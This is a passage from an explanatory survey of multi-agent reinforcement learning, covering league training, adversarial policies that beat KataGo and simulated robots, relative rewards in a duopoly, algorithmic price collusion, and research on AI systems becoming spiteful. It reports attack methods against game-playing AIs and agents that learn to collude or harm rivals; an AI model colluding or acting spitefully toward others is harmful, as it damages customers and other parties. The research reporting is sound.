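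Squaring the loss rate rewards fixing the worst matchup, even if the learner does somewhat worse in the easy ones. Vinyals and colleagues describe this type of weighting as a smooth approximation to maximising the learner's lowest win rate, whereas giving every opponent an equal share of games maximises the average. The x(1 − x) weighting rewards progress against equally skilled opponents, against whom a small gain in skill changes the results most under the Elo formula.

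Because the weights depend on current results, the squared rule also limits forgetting. If the learner's win rate against the easiest opponent fell from 90% to 50%, that opponent's share of the games would rise from 1% to 19%. The rule also gives the learner more practice against rare counter-strategies. In a pool with one exploiter that the learner beats 10% of the time and 99 players that it beats 90% of the time, equal shares would give the exploiter 1% of the games, while squared loss rates would give it 45%. The drawback is that the learner loses most of its games, so training has few wins to reinforce.

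### What the league contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the method in smaller experiments, with one map, one race and ten billion training steps. They rated the main agents against a fixed set of test agents. To measure forgetting, they recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
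|---|---|---|
| Current agent only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Past versions, equal shares | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current, half prioritised past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

The half-and-half mixture produced the strongest agents and the least forgetting. Pure self-play came within 21 rating points of it but led to far more forgetting. At a typical point in training, the self-play agent lost more often than it won against at least one of its past versions. Training only against past versions prevented most of this forgetting, but the agents were much weaker after the same number of steps. They might have caught up if trained for longer.

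These four runs used no exploiters. Adding main exploiters to the half-and-half mixture raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The same additions raised relative population performance, which measures how well each league's best mixture of players does, from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. The test agents included 20 early league exploiters from the full training run, so agents that had trained against similar opponents may have somewhat inflated ratings.

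Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three players in the full league, with each player beating the next at least 70% of the time. About 3,000,000 of these cycles included at least one exploiter, while only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. This is partly because nine of the twelve learning agents were exploiters, but the main agents also improved fairly steadily, with newer versions consistently beating older ones.

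AlphaStar's final agents were rated above 99.8% of ranked human players on the game's European server. They played under anonymous accounts, so people had little chance to study them for weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test therefore doesn't measure how exploitable the agents would be in repeated play. Later work has concentrated on finding weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* trains exploiters to pursue specific goals, and reports that they find weaknesses much better than AlphaStar's exploiters did.

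### Other ways to mix old and new opponents

OpenAI Five, which beat the professional team OG at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, trained without exploiters. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), it played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against past versions so it wouldn't forget how to handle a wide variety of opponents.

Each past version i had a quality score qᵢ, and the system chose it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^(qᵢ). A new copy joined every ten iterations with the highest existing score. Whenever the learner beat version i, the system lowered that version's score:

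qᵢ ← qᵢ − η / (N pᵢ)

Here N is the number of past versions and η is 0.01. The score didn't change when the learner lost. Dividing by pᵢ corrects for some versions playing more often than others. On average, a version's score falls by η/N times the learner's win rate against it, so a version that the learner beats 90% of the time loses score nine times as fast as one it beats 10% of the time. Scores never rise, so if the learner forgot how to beat an old version, that version would regain its share of games only as the other scores fell. AlphaStar's rule would raise that version's share as soon as the learner's estimated win rate against it dropped.

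In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues had already proposed a general version of training against a stored population, called policy-space response oracles. The method keeps a table of how the stored policies do against one another and uses it in each round to choose the mixture of opponents that the next policy trains against.

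Several older methods are special cases that use different mixtures. Iterated best response puts all the weight on the newest finished policy, and it cycles forever in rock-paper-scissors. Fictitious play weights all finished policies equally. Double oracle uses the Nash equilibrium of the table. In rock-paper-scissors, if it starts from rock, it adds paper and then scissors. The equilibrium is then an equal mixture of all three moves, which no reply can beat on average.

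Double oracle had to include every move before it reached this point, which would be impossible in a game as large as StarCraft. Lanctot and colleagues also warn that an equilibrium may give no weight to many stored policies, so a new policy would get no practice against them even though somebody might play that way later. Their version therefore guarantees every stored policy a minimum share of the games.

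### Evolving programs for Core War

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer. The computer runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. Warriors can crash their opponents by overwriting their code, and the last one running wins.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to evolve warriors. A search program repeatedly picked a saved warrior, asked the model to modify it, ran the result against a set of opponents and kept it if it scored well enough. Competition changed the warriors' code and did not change the model's weights, but the scores still depended on the opponents.

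A battle between N warriors distributes N points evenly over its duration, and the warriors still alive at each moment split that moment's points equally. In a two-warrior battle, each warrior gets 1 point if both survive to the end. If one crashes halfway through, it gets 0.5 and the survivor gets 1.5.

To preserve variety, the search sorted warriors into a grid by how much memory they used and how many threads, or parallel processes, they started. It kept the best warrior in each cell, so an unusual design could survive even if a more common one scored higher.

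In the simplest experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran 294 searches, each against a different fixed warrior written by a person. For 96.3% of these human warriors, at least one evolved warrior could win or tie, but the average evolved warrior could beat or tie only 27.9% of them. The evolved warriors were over-specialised because the score rewarded anything that worked against one opponent, including methods that failed against most others.

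The first round of the main experiment evolved a warrior to beat a human-written one, and the winner joined the list of opponents. Each later round evolved a new warrior to beat its K most recent predecessors, with K set between 1 and 10. At K = 10, the new warrior faced all of them in the same battle.

Across 96 starting warriors, increasing K from 1 to 10 reduced the number of three-way cycles by 77%. The warriors also became more general at every value of K, beating or tying a larger share of 317 human-written warriors that they had not trained against. This gain occurred even when K was 1, so it did not require a longer history. One possible reason is that every search started with all the earlier champions in its grid, so their code was available to build on even when the older ones no longer served as opponents.

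Warriors from different runs also came to perform more alike against the human warriors, although their code remained as varied. Kumar and colleagues describe this convergence in performance as a weak tendency that appears only when they combine many runs. Within a run, behaviour changed more slowly in later rounds. The design partly caused this slowdown, because each new opponent makes up a smaller share of a longer list.

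### When competition stops producing improvement

Over-specialisation and cycles are familiar problems in coevolution, the study of populations that evolve in competition with each other. In 2001, Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack used very simple number games to demonstrate over-specialisation and another problem, loss of gradient. Sevan Ficici and Pollack had described a further problem, mediocre stable states, in 1998.

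Loss of gradient happens when one side becomes so dominant that small improvements no longer affect the results. It is then hard during training to tell a slightly better version of either side from the original, as it is when two players' Elo ratings are far apart.

A store of past opponents can help by supplying easier ones, which is why AlphaStar's main exploiters fell back on older main agents. Core War's scoring helps in another way, by giving a loser points for the time it survived. In a two-warrior battle, one that crashes halfway through gets 0.5 and one that crashes after a tenth of the time gets 0.1. The search can therefore rank losing warriors by how long they survived.

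In a mediocre stable state, both sides stay at a modest level because every small change makes their results worse, even though much better strategies exist. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a StarCraft agent that has learned to fight with ground units and will do worse if it starts building aircraft before it knows how to use them. Two such agents could get stuck in this state, fighting evenly matched ground battles indefinitely. Storing their past versions wouldn't help, because those would use ground units too.

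New strategies then have to come from somewhere else, and AlphaStar got many of them from human games. In the smaller experiments, an agent trained without any human data reached a rating of only 149, compared with 936 for imitation alone and 1,540 for the standard combination of imitation and reinforcement learning. That agent may have needed more time, so its low rating doesn't prove that it had reached a stable state. In Core War, the grid helped preserve unusual designs. When Kumar and colleagues replaced it with a single cell, the search found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

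### Recent or varied opponents?

*ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) used simulated badminton to compare training against recent opponents with training against a more varied pool. It rewarded agents only for winning a rally. For the first three million steps, they played mainly against six saved versions, with a preference for the newest. Training then split into two branches, one of which kept the same kind of pool. In the other, 70% of the opponents came from a wider range of past versions, and most of the rest were recent versions or simple hand-written players.

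Over five runs with different random seeds, agents trained against recent opponents levelled off at around three million steps, while those trained against the varied pool kept improving until five or six million. Later agents usually beat earlier ones but lost some matchups. The varied pool also had a larger share of hand-written opponents (10% rather than 5%), so past versions may not explain the whole improvement.

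The drone experiment gave a less clear result. Tang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing opponents: the latest version only, past versions in equal shares, and past versions weighted mainly by loss rate. Evaders trained against past versions were better at avoiding a simple hand-written pursuer, which kept them in view 5% to 6% of the time, compared with 12% for evaders trained only against the latest version. But training only against the latest version gave the best average results for both pursuers and evaders when they faced learned opponents from all three methods.

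That average came from only two training runs per method, and it depended on the test opponents. Pursuers trained against the latest version outperformed the other pursuers only against evaders trained the same way. Pursuers trained with loss-rate weighting did best against the other two groups of evaders, so they would have ranked first if the test had included only those two.

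## Go: superhuman players that lose to a weak but specialised opponent

Testing a player against only a few opponents can miss the one that would beat it most often. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary specifically to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go-playing program. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it won over 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo plays much better than any human.

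### How KataGo learns

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it, which removes the whole group from the board.

For any position, KataGo's neural network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, a tree search uses these outputs to explore how the game might continue. Each visit in the search adds one position to the tree, so more visits usually mean better play.

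KataGo trains on games against itself. The updates shift the network's move probabilities towards the moves its search favoured, and its estimates of who will win towards the actual results. This training used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a V100, a data-centre graphics chip. Wang and colleagues estimate that the resulting network plays about as well as a top-100 European player without search, and much better than the best humans with 4,096 search visits per move.

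### Training against a frozen opponent

The method builds on the attacks on simulated robots in *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019). The attacker freezes the target and trains a new policy to beat it. Because the target no longer learns, it is in effect a fixed part of the environment, which removes the non-stationarity of self-play.

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary much as KataGo trains, with two main changes. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it wouldn't learn to imitate KataGo. And when its search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to predict the move. The researchers could query that network but didn't use its internal weights.

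The adversary started with a random network, which would have lost almost every game to the full KataGo. It therefore played early versions of KataGo first and moved to a stronger one each time it won often enough. Later in training, the researchers also increased how much KataGo searched before each move.

The adversary had much the same role as AlphaStar's main exploiters, but KataGo, unlike AlphaStar's main agents, had never trained against an exploiter.

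### The passing trick

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to stop playing too early.

A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. Under the rules KataGo used, a computer then counts the board as it stands, and an area containing both players' stones may count for neither. The adversary secured one corner and left weak stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo could have captured these stones but passed instead. The adversary then passed too and won, because its corner counted and KataGo's area did not.

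Human players normally agree that the weak stones are lost and remove them before counting, so some people suggested that KataGo was just following human custom. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under the computer rules and that they had switched off its optional features for human-style endings.

The researchers then patched KataGo so that it couldn't pass while it had any legal move outside its own secure territory, even a harmful one. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The patch also created a new weakness, because in some positions any move loses stones and passing is best. Another adversary learned to set up such positions.

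### The encircled group

When Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the patched KataGo, the new adversary found a different strategy. It builds a group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The adversary surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the empty points next to it. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. Its estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before it loses the ring.

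| KataGo's search per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | Original | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move even on a fast home computer. The adversary's win rate at that level was measured over only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. The adversary used only 600 visits per move, and giving it more didn't help. Its training took just under 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

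The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against. People could use the strategy more flexibly than the adversary could. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

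In ordinary play, KataGo is stronger than top human players. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports that the South Korean champion Shin Jin-seo won a three-game series against KataGo in July 2026. But Shin started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move.

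### What the cycle does to ratings

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no single rating scale can fit these results. Under the Elo formula, a 97.3% win rate puts the adversary about 620 points above KataGo. An amateur who usually beats the adversary would need an even higher rating, despite having almost no chance against KataGo.

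Ratings do not reveal KataGo's weakness if the adversary is not in the rating pool. KataGo's training website bases its ratings on about two million games between KataGo networks, using a variety of networks, according to the site, "to avoid rock-paper-scissors". This helps against cycles among those networks but cannot reveal a weakness they share. Even if the adversary played one in every thousand of KataGo's rating games, KataGo's average win rate would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points.

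KataGo looks much weaker when measured by exploitability than by rating. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the players play each colour equally often, the value of the game is zero. The adversary's 97.3% win rate then means that KataGo with 4,096 visits has an exploitability of at least 0.95, close to that of a player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors.

Timbers and colleagues independently developed a similar test and applied it to a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program. Wang and colleagues report that the Timbers attacker won 90% of its games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits, which implies exploitabilities of at least 0.80 and 0.30. At 800 visits, AlphaZero was probably at professional level but not clearly superhuman. A better attack might have won more often, so these lower win rates don't prove that AlphaZero was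 safer than KataGo.

Two players can also be evenly matched against each other but differ widely in how exploitable they are. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), agents for a digital card game were closely matched when they played each other but 28 points apart against opponents trained to exploit them. Only one opponent was trained against each agent, so the exact gap is uncertain.

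### Why self-play didn't correct the mistake

In self-play, a mistake lowers the reward only if a copy of the learner creates the situation where it matters and then exploits it. Suppose a ring matters in one game in 1,000 and the copy attacks it successfully in 1% of those games. The learner then loses only one game in 100,000 to the mistake, so training gives it little weight. Against an opponent that can create a ring in nearly every game and always attacks it, the learner loses almost every game to the same mistake.

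Self-play may even reinforce the mistake. If both sides wrongly treat a ring as safe, neither attacks it, and its owner often wins. Training then moves the network's estimate further towards a win for the owner, although a good attack would have captured the ring.

This explains why self-play can produce superhuman players that aren't robust. The convergence guarantees for idealised self-play don't apply to a single network after a limited amount of training. The result also complicates the spinning-top hypothesis, because this cycle connects the top of the skill range with the bottom.

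KataGo's developer had already seen signs of such gaps. Jane Street's earlier post about KataGo, *Updates and a New Run*, listed large-scale fights and certain unusual shapes as known weaknesses of otherwise superhuman programs.

### Simulated robots that fall over

Training against past opponents doesn't guarantee robustness either. The robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked had trained against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps, while the adversaries trained for only 20 million.

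In one game, a human-shaped runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It collapsed into a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without any contact.

Gleave and colleagues then replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed, ordinary value. This "blind" runner beat the adversary 99% of the time, so the adversary had been winning through what the runner observed. But the blind runner lost to the normal blocker 78% of the time, compared with 47% for the original runner, so which runner was better depended on the opponent.

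Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliar behaviour alone wasn't enough to make the runner fall. Blockers had to learn the particular positions that disrupted the runner.

Further training against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. A runner that trained only against the adversary forgot how to play against the normal blocker, while one that trained against both lost to the normal blocker somewhat more often than before. New adversaries then beat both runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original runner, this time by lying down and tripping them. These robots were not especially capable, but the Go results show that even superhuman skill is not enough to resist such attacks.

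### Repairs and renewed attacks

KataGo's developer began repairing the ring weakness in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions that arise during the attack. This exposed KataGo to rings that self-play would otherwise rarely have produced. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and two alternatives in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table also includes the earlier results from Wang and colleagues, and its visit counts are for the program under attack.

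| Repair | Win rate of an earlier attack | Win rate after renewed training |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on early passing | 0% | 95.7% (4,096 visits) |
| Self-play from ring positions, May 2023 network | 0% (32 visits) | 47% (4,096 visits) |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Under 5% (256 visits) | 42% (65,536 visits) |
| Different network design | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% (65,536 visits) |

More training from ring positions didn't solve the problem. By December 2023, KataGo had received more than twice as much of this training as the May 2023 network, but a retrained adversary still won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the same adversary won 27% of games at 65,536 visits. The developer added positions from the newer attacks in February 2024. Another adversary then won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, even at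 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift attack" that doesn't use a ring. KataGo gives up two stones, apparently to capture one in return, but the recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. As a result, one of the adversary's lost groups comes back to life. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it worked less well with more search.

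Training in rounds was meant to prepare KataGo for a wider range of attacks. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then a new adversary trained against the improved defender. With enough search, each defender could usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and most adversaries could beat all the earlier defenders. Training therefore kept producing new attacks rather than simply returning to old strategies. Overall, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence.

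A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the final defender's training computation, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The repair therefore made the program harder to beat, especially when it searched more.

The remaining repair was to change the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached roughly top-human strength at 32,768 visits but had the same weakness. Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation. Self-play remains a likely cause, although the problem could also lie in deep learning more generally.

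Lack of experience with rings can't be the whole explanation either. The repaired networks had seen many rings and still lost to new ones that differed in size, position or the stones inside them, which are differences people find trivial. Self-play can explain why the original mistake survived, but the failed repairs suggest that the networks also generalise poorly from one ring to another.

KataGo's release notes *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) describe a change from April 2025 that makes the search properly consider both passing and playing on when a pass would end the game. This change is relevant to the passing trick, but only when KataGo searches enough. KataGo's self-play also switched to transformer networks in August and September 2026. They are stronger than its earlier networks, but the vision-transformer result gives little reason to expect the new design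 alone to fix the ring weakness.

### Is some weakness inevitable?

A fixed policy could in principle play Go perfectly, because the game has no chance or hidden information. But nobody can compute such a policy, so every real program must have some weakness, as Wang and colleagues accept. It was therefore not a surprise that a winning strategy against KataGo existed.

The adversary that beat KataGo was surprisingly weak and couldn't beat amateurs. A much better Go program would also have beaten KataGo, but it would have beaten amateurs too. A program can be imperfect without losing to an opponent this weak. Human players can learn both to use the adversary's strategy and to defend against it.

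Tseng and colleagues therefore ask more specific questions: whether a program makes losing mistakes that a human would avoid, how much computation an attacker needs to beat it, and whether extra search protects it. All of their repaired programs still made such mistakes. But Wang and colleagues found that an attacker needed more computation for each gain in win rate against a repaired KataGo than against the original. They think that with much more training of this kind, finding an attack might take too much computation to be practical.

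The attackers could also practise without limit against an opponent that couldn't adapt. A person who lost a large ring would probably watch for the next one, but a frozen program will make the same mistake again. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the defender while the attacker is still learning, or replacing ordinary self-play with population training or DeepNash's method. They didn't test any of these in Go.

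## A two-firm market: what changes when profit relative to a rival is rewarded

In Go and StarCraft, one player's win is the other's loss, so rewarding a player for beating the opponent is the same as rewarding it for doing well. In a market, two firms can both earn a lot or both earn nothing, so rewarding a firm for earning more than its rival teaches different behaviour from rewarding it for profit. It can teach the firm to give up some of its own profit to hurt its rival.

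### Two firms and two rewards

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost. They choose quantities q₁ and q₂, and every unit sells for 12 − q₁ − q₂. Economists call this kind of market a Cournot duopoly. Firm 1's profit is

π₁ = q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂)

If each firm's reward is its own profit, firm 1's best reply is q₁ = 6 − q₂/2. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 4 units, the price is 4 and each firm earns 16. If each produced 3 units instead, each would earn 18, but either firm could then increase its profit by producing more.

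Now suppose that each firm's reward is its own profit minus its rival's:

π₁ − π₂ = (q₁ − q₂)(12 − q₁ − q₂) = (12q₁ − q₁²) − (12q₂ − q₂²)

Firm 1 controls only the first bracket, which is largest when q₁ is 6, so it makes 6 whatever its rival does. The rival does the same, so the price falls to zero and both earn nothing. The table shows firm 1's profit, followed by its rival's.

| Firm 1 makes | Rival makes 3 | Rival makes 4 | Rival makes 6 |
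|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18, 18 | 15, 20 | 9, 18 |
| 4 | 20, 15 | 16, 16 | 8, 12 |
| 6 | 18, 9 | 12, 8 | 0, 0 |

If a firm produces 6 units while its rival still produces 4, the firm earns 12 and the rival earns 8. The firm comes out ahead, but it could have earned 16, so it has given up 4 in profit to reduce its rival's profit by 8.

Self-play has none of the problems in this game that it had in the earlier cases. Each firm has a rating of 12q − q², and its reward is its own rating minus its rival's, so the game is purely transitive in Balduzzi and colleagues' strict sense. Producing 6 is the best policy against every opponent, so its exploitability is zero. Stored opponents or a more stable update rule would only help training reach that policy.

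A designer could also subtract only part of the rival's profit. If the reward is π₁ − λπ₂, each firm produces 12/(3 − λ) units at equilibrium.

| Weight λ | Quantity each | Price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (rival's profit added) | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| ½ | 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Customers benefit from the firms' lost profit, since a price equal to cost is the best outcome for them. Whether a relative reward does harm overall therefore depends on who else it affects.

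### Selection among a few competitors

Relative rewards can arise without anyone designing them. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring than its competitors, and W. D. Hamilton showed in 1970 that it can favour spite, which in biology means behaviour that harms both the animal and another. In *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (1988), Schaffer found that strategies able to resist invasion by mutants in a finite population are spiteful in a related sense, because they work partly by lowering competitors' payoffs. This effect is stronger in smaller populations.

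The duopoly shows why population size matters. Suppose N firms meet in random pairs and one of them raises its output. This harms whichever firm it meets, but each of the other firms meets it in only one of every N − 1 markets it enters, on average. The other firms' average profit therefore falls by 1/(N − 1) of the harm, so selection has the same effect as the weighted reward with λ = 1/(N − 1). The stable quantity is 6 with two firms, 4.8 with three and about 4.1 with eleven.

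If all the firms sell in a single market, adding more firms doesn't dilute the effect, because the lower price hurts every competitor at once. In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, Schaffer (1989) used this to challenge Milton Friedman's conjecture that the firms that survive competition are the ones that maximise profit. A firm large enough to affect the price can sacrifice some profit, harm its profit-maximising competitors more, and be more likely to survive than they are.

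In *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, a 1996 working paper published as an article in 1997, Vega-Redondo reached the same outcome through imitation. Firms copy the quantity of whichever firm earned the most profit, and occasionally try a different one. Suppose both firms in the duopoly make 4 units and one tries 5. Its profit falls from 16 to 15, but its rival's falls to 12, so the rival copies it and both earn 10. If one then tries 6, it earns 6 and its rival earns 5, so the rival copies it and both earn nothing. A firm that goes back to 5 earns 5 while its rival earns 6, so the rival doesn't copy it. In the long run, all firms produce the quantity at which price equals the cost of one more unit.

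Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2008), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, showed that this result no longer holds if one firm has even slightly lower fixed costs. The other firms may copy whatever quantity it switches to, because they mistake its cost advantage for a better choice of quantity.

Apesteguia and colleagues then tested the prediction on 45 students, who played a similar game in groups of three for 60 rounds. The students saw one another's choices and payoffs but not the formula behind them. Own-profit maximisers would have made 30 units each at equilibrium, and the competitive quantity was 40. The students averaged 34.1 units in groups without a bonus and 34.7 in groups where one player secretly received a fixed bonus, so the bonus didn't disrupt competition, although the imitation theory predicted it would. Profits were about 40% below the equilibrium level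 in both conditions. The researchers suggest that the students may have been trying to maximise relative payoffs, since a fixed bonus doesn't change which quantity maximises them, but the experiment couldn't confirm this.

Learning algorithms can produce a similar difference. *An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning* (Vriend, 2000) simulated firms with genetic algorithms, which keep and recombine the more successful rules in a pool. When the algorithm selected among the rules of different firms, output reached the competitive level. When each firm selected only among its own rules, output settled at the Cournot-Nash equilibrium.

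The contrast between social and individual learning is not fully reliable. Arifovic and Maschek (2006), in *Revisiting Individual Evolutionary Learning in the Cobweb Model*, cite earlier work by Arifovic in which both kinds of learning led to the competitive outcome. Vallee and Yildizoglu (2007), in *Convergence in Finite Cournot Oligopoly with Social and Individual Learning*, report that Arifovic and Maschek questioned the details of Vriend's algorithm and the firms' cost structure. Vallee and Yildizoglu's own analysis supports part of Vriend's result. They find that selection between firms cannot settle at the Cournot-Nash equilibrium, while individual learning can under some conditions.

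Developers can introduce a relative reward by accident. If they train several agents in a shared market, each on its own profit, and then keep only the highest earner, this selection favours an agent that lowered the others' profits.

### Effort, sabotage and risk in tournaments

Many employers reward rank instead of a difference in profit, for example by promoting the best of several managers. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) model two workers who compete for a prize W₁, with W₂ for the loser. Each worker's output is effort μ plus luck, and effort costs C(μ). At equilibrium,

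(W₁ − W₂) g(0) = C′(μ)

The right-hand side is the cost of a little more effort. On the left, g(0) measures how likely it is that the workers' luck is close enough for a little more effort to decide the contest. If each worker's luck is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, g(0) is about 0.28/σ. With an effort cost of μ²/2 and a prize gap of 10, each worker chooses an effort of 2.8 when σ is 1 and 1.4 when σ is 2.

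Only the gap between the prizes affects effort, and winning by more earns nothing extra. Lazear and Rosen prove that when workers are indifferent to risk, the right gap produces the same efficient effort as paying for each unit of output. The employer only needs to know who produced more, which is often easier to observe than how much each worker produced.

The model assumes that workers can't affect each other's output. If they can, lowering a colleague's output by one unit improves the chance of winning as much as raising one's own by one unit. A larger prize gap then encourages sabotage as well as effort. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argues that employers who reward relative performance should narrow pay differences somewhat to reduce uncooperative behaviour.

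The workers in Lazear and Rosen's model also can't choose how much risk to take. When contestants can, rewarding only first place may favour a policy that is worse on average. Suppose a contestant faces nine rivals whose scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Contestant's policy | Average score | Standard deviation | Chance of beating a given rival | Chance of first place |
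|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| Riskier | 0 | 2 | 50% | 24% |
| Riskier and worse | −0.5 | 2 | 41% | 17% |

A reward for the share of rivals beaten would favour the ordinary policy over the riskier, worse one, but a reward for first place would do the opposite. With only two contestants, extra risk makes no difference if they are evenly matched, but it helps one who is behind. A contestant whose average is one point below its only rival's wins 24% of the time with a standard deviation of 1 and 33% with a standard deviation of 2.

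### Shared luck and collusion

Comparisons can also remove noise. Suppose each worker's output depends on their own luck, with a standard deviation of 1, and on the state of the economy, with a standard deviation of 3. The variance of one worker's output is 1 + 9 = 10. The economy affects both workers equally, so it cancels out of the difference between their outputs, which has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. If the economy had no effect, comparing the workers would double the variance from 1 to 2.

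A relative reward can also discourage collusion. If each firm's reward subtracts the rival's whole profit, the two rewards always add up to zero, so the firms gain nothing in total by raising the price together. Lundgren's patent application *Method and apparatus for preventing oligopoly collusion* proposes paying managers for relative profit for this reason. Subtracting only part of the rival's profit leaves the firms some reason to collude. With λ = ½, each firm's reward is about 5.8 at equilibrium and 9 if both restrict output to 3. With three or more firms, two could also cooperate at the expense of a third.

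Two learners that are each rewarded for their own profit can both gain if they both charge more, and in simulations they often capture part of that gain. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues trained pairs of pricing agents with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. Each agent saw only the previous round's prices and chose among 15 possible prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs. The Nash equilibrium price for a single round was about 1.47, and the price that maximised joint profit was about 1.93. On average, the agents' prices ended up 67% of the way from the lower price to the higher.

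Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to undercut the other for a round. The other lowered its price in response, and both then returned to high prices. They interpreted this as a punishment that made undercutting unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same pattern, but they also found it when they forced an agent to raise its price. They then computed each agent's best possible reply to a partner whose strategy was held fixed, and it increased profits by 17.5% on average. They concluded that high prices lasted because the agents had stopped exploring and so never tried the deviations that would have been more profitable.

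The agents had also adapted to their training partners. When the researchers paired frozen agents from different runs, prices fell to 13% of the way from the Nash price to the joint-profit price. High prices among agents that trained together are therefore weak evidence that any of them has learned a collusive strategy it could use with other agents.

Other work is mixed on how general this collusion is. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2023) lets two players choose how much their Q-learning algorithms explore, and proves that for a class of games, both players earn more in every equilibrium than in the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. But *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites research in which enough exploration eliminated collusion, and notes that there is little evidence that real pricing systems commonly use Q-learning.

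### Do trained models become spiteful?

The firm that makes 6 doesn't need a lasting preference for harming others. It might make 4 as soon as its reward changed. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) focus on AI systems that acquire such a preference and keep it after training. They define an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences.

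They argue that training could produce spite in several ways. If developers keep the highest-scoring agent in a group, an agent can improve its chances of being selected by harming the others. Spite might also be useful as a commitment. In the duopoly, a rival that maximises its own profit and knows that the other firm will always make 6 does best by cutting back to 3. The aggressive firm then earns 18, compared with 16 at the ordinary equilibrium. So even a reward for own profit can favour aggression when rivals adapt to it. Models might also imitate vengeful behaviour in human data, or generalise badly from situations in which punishment was justified.

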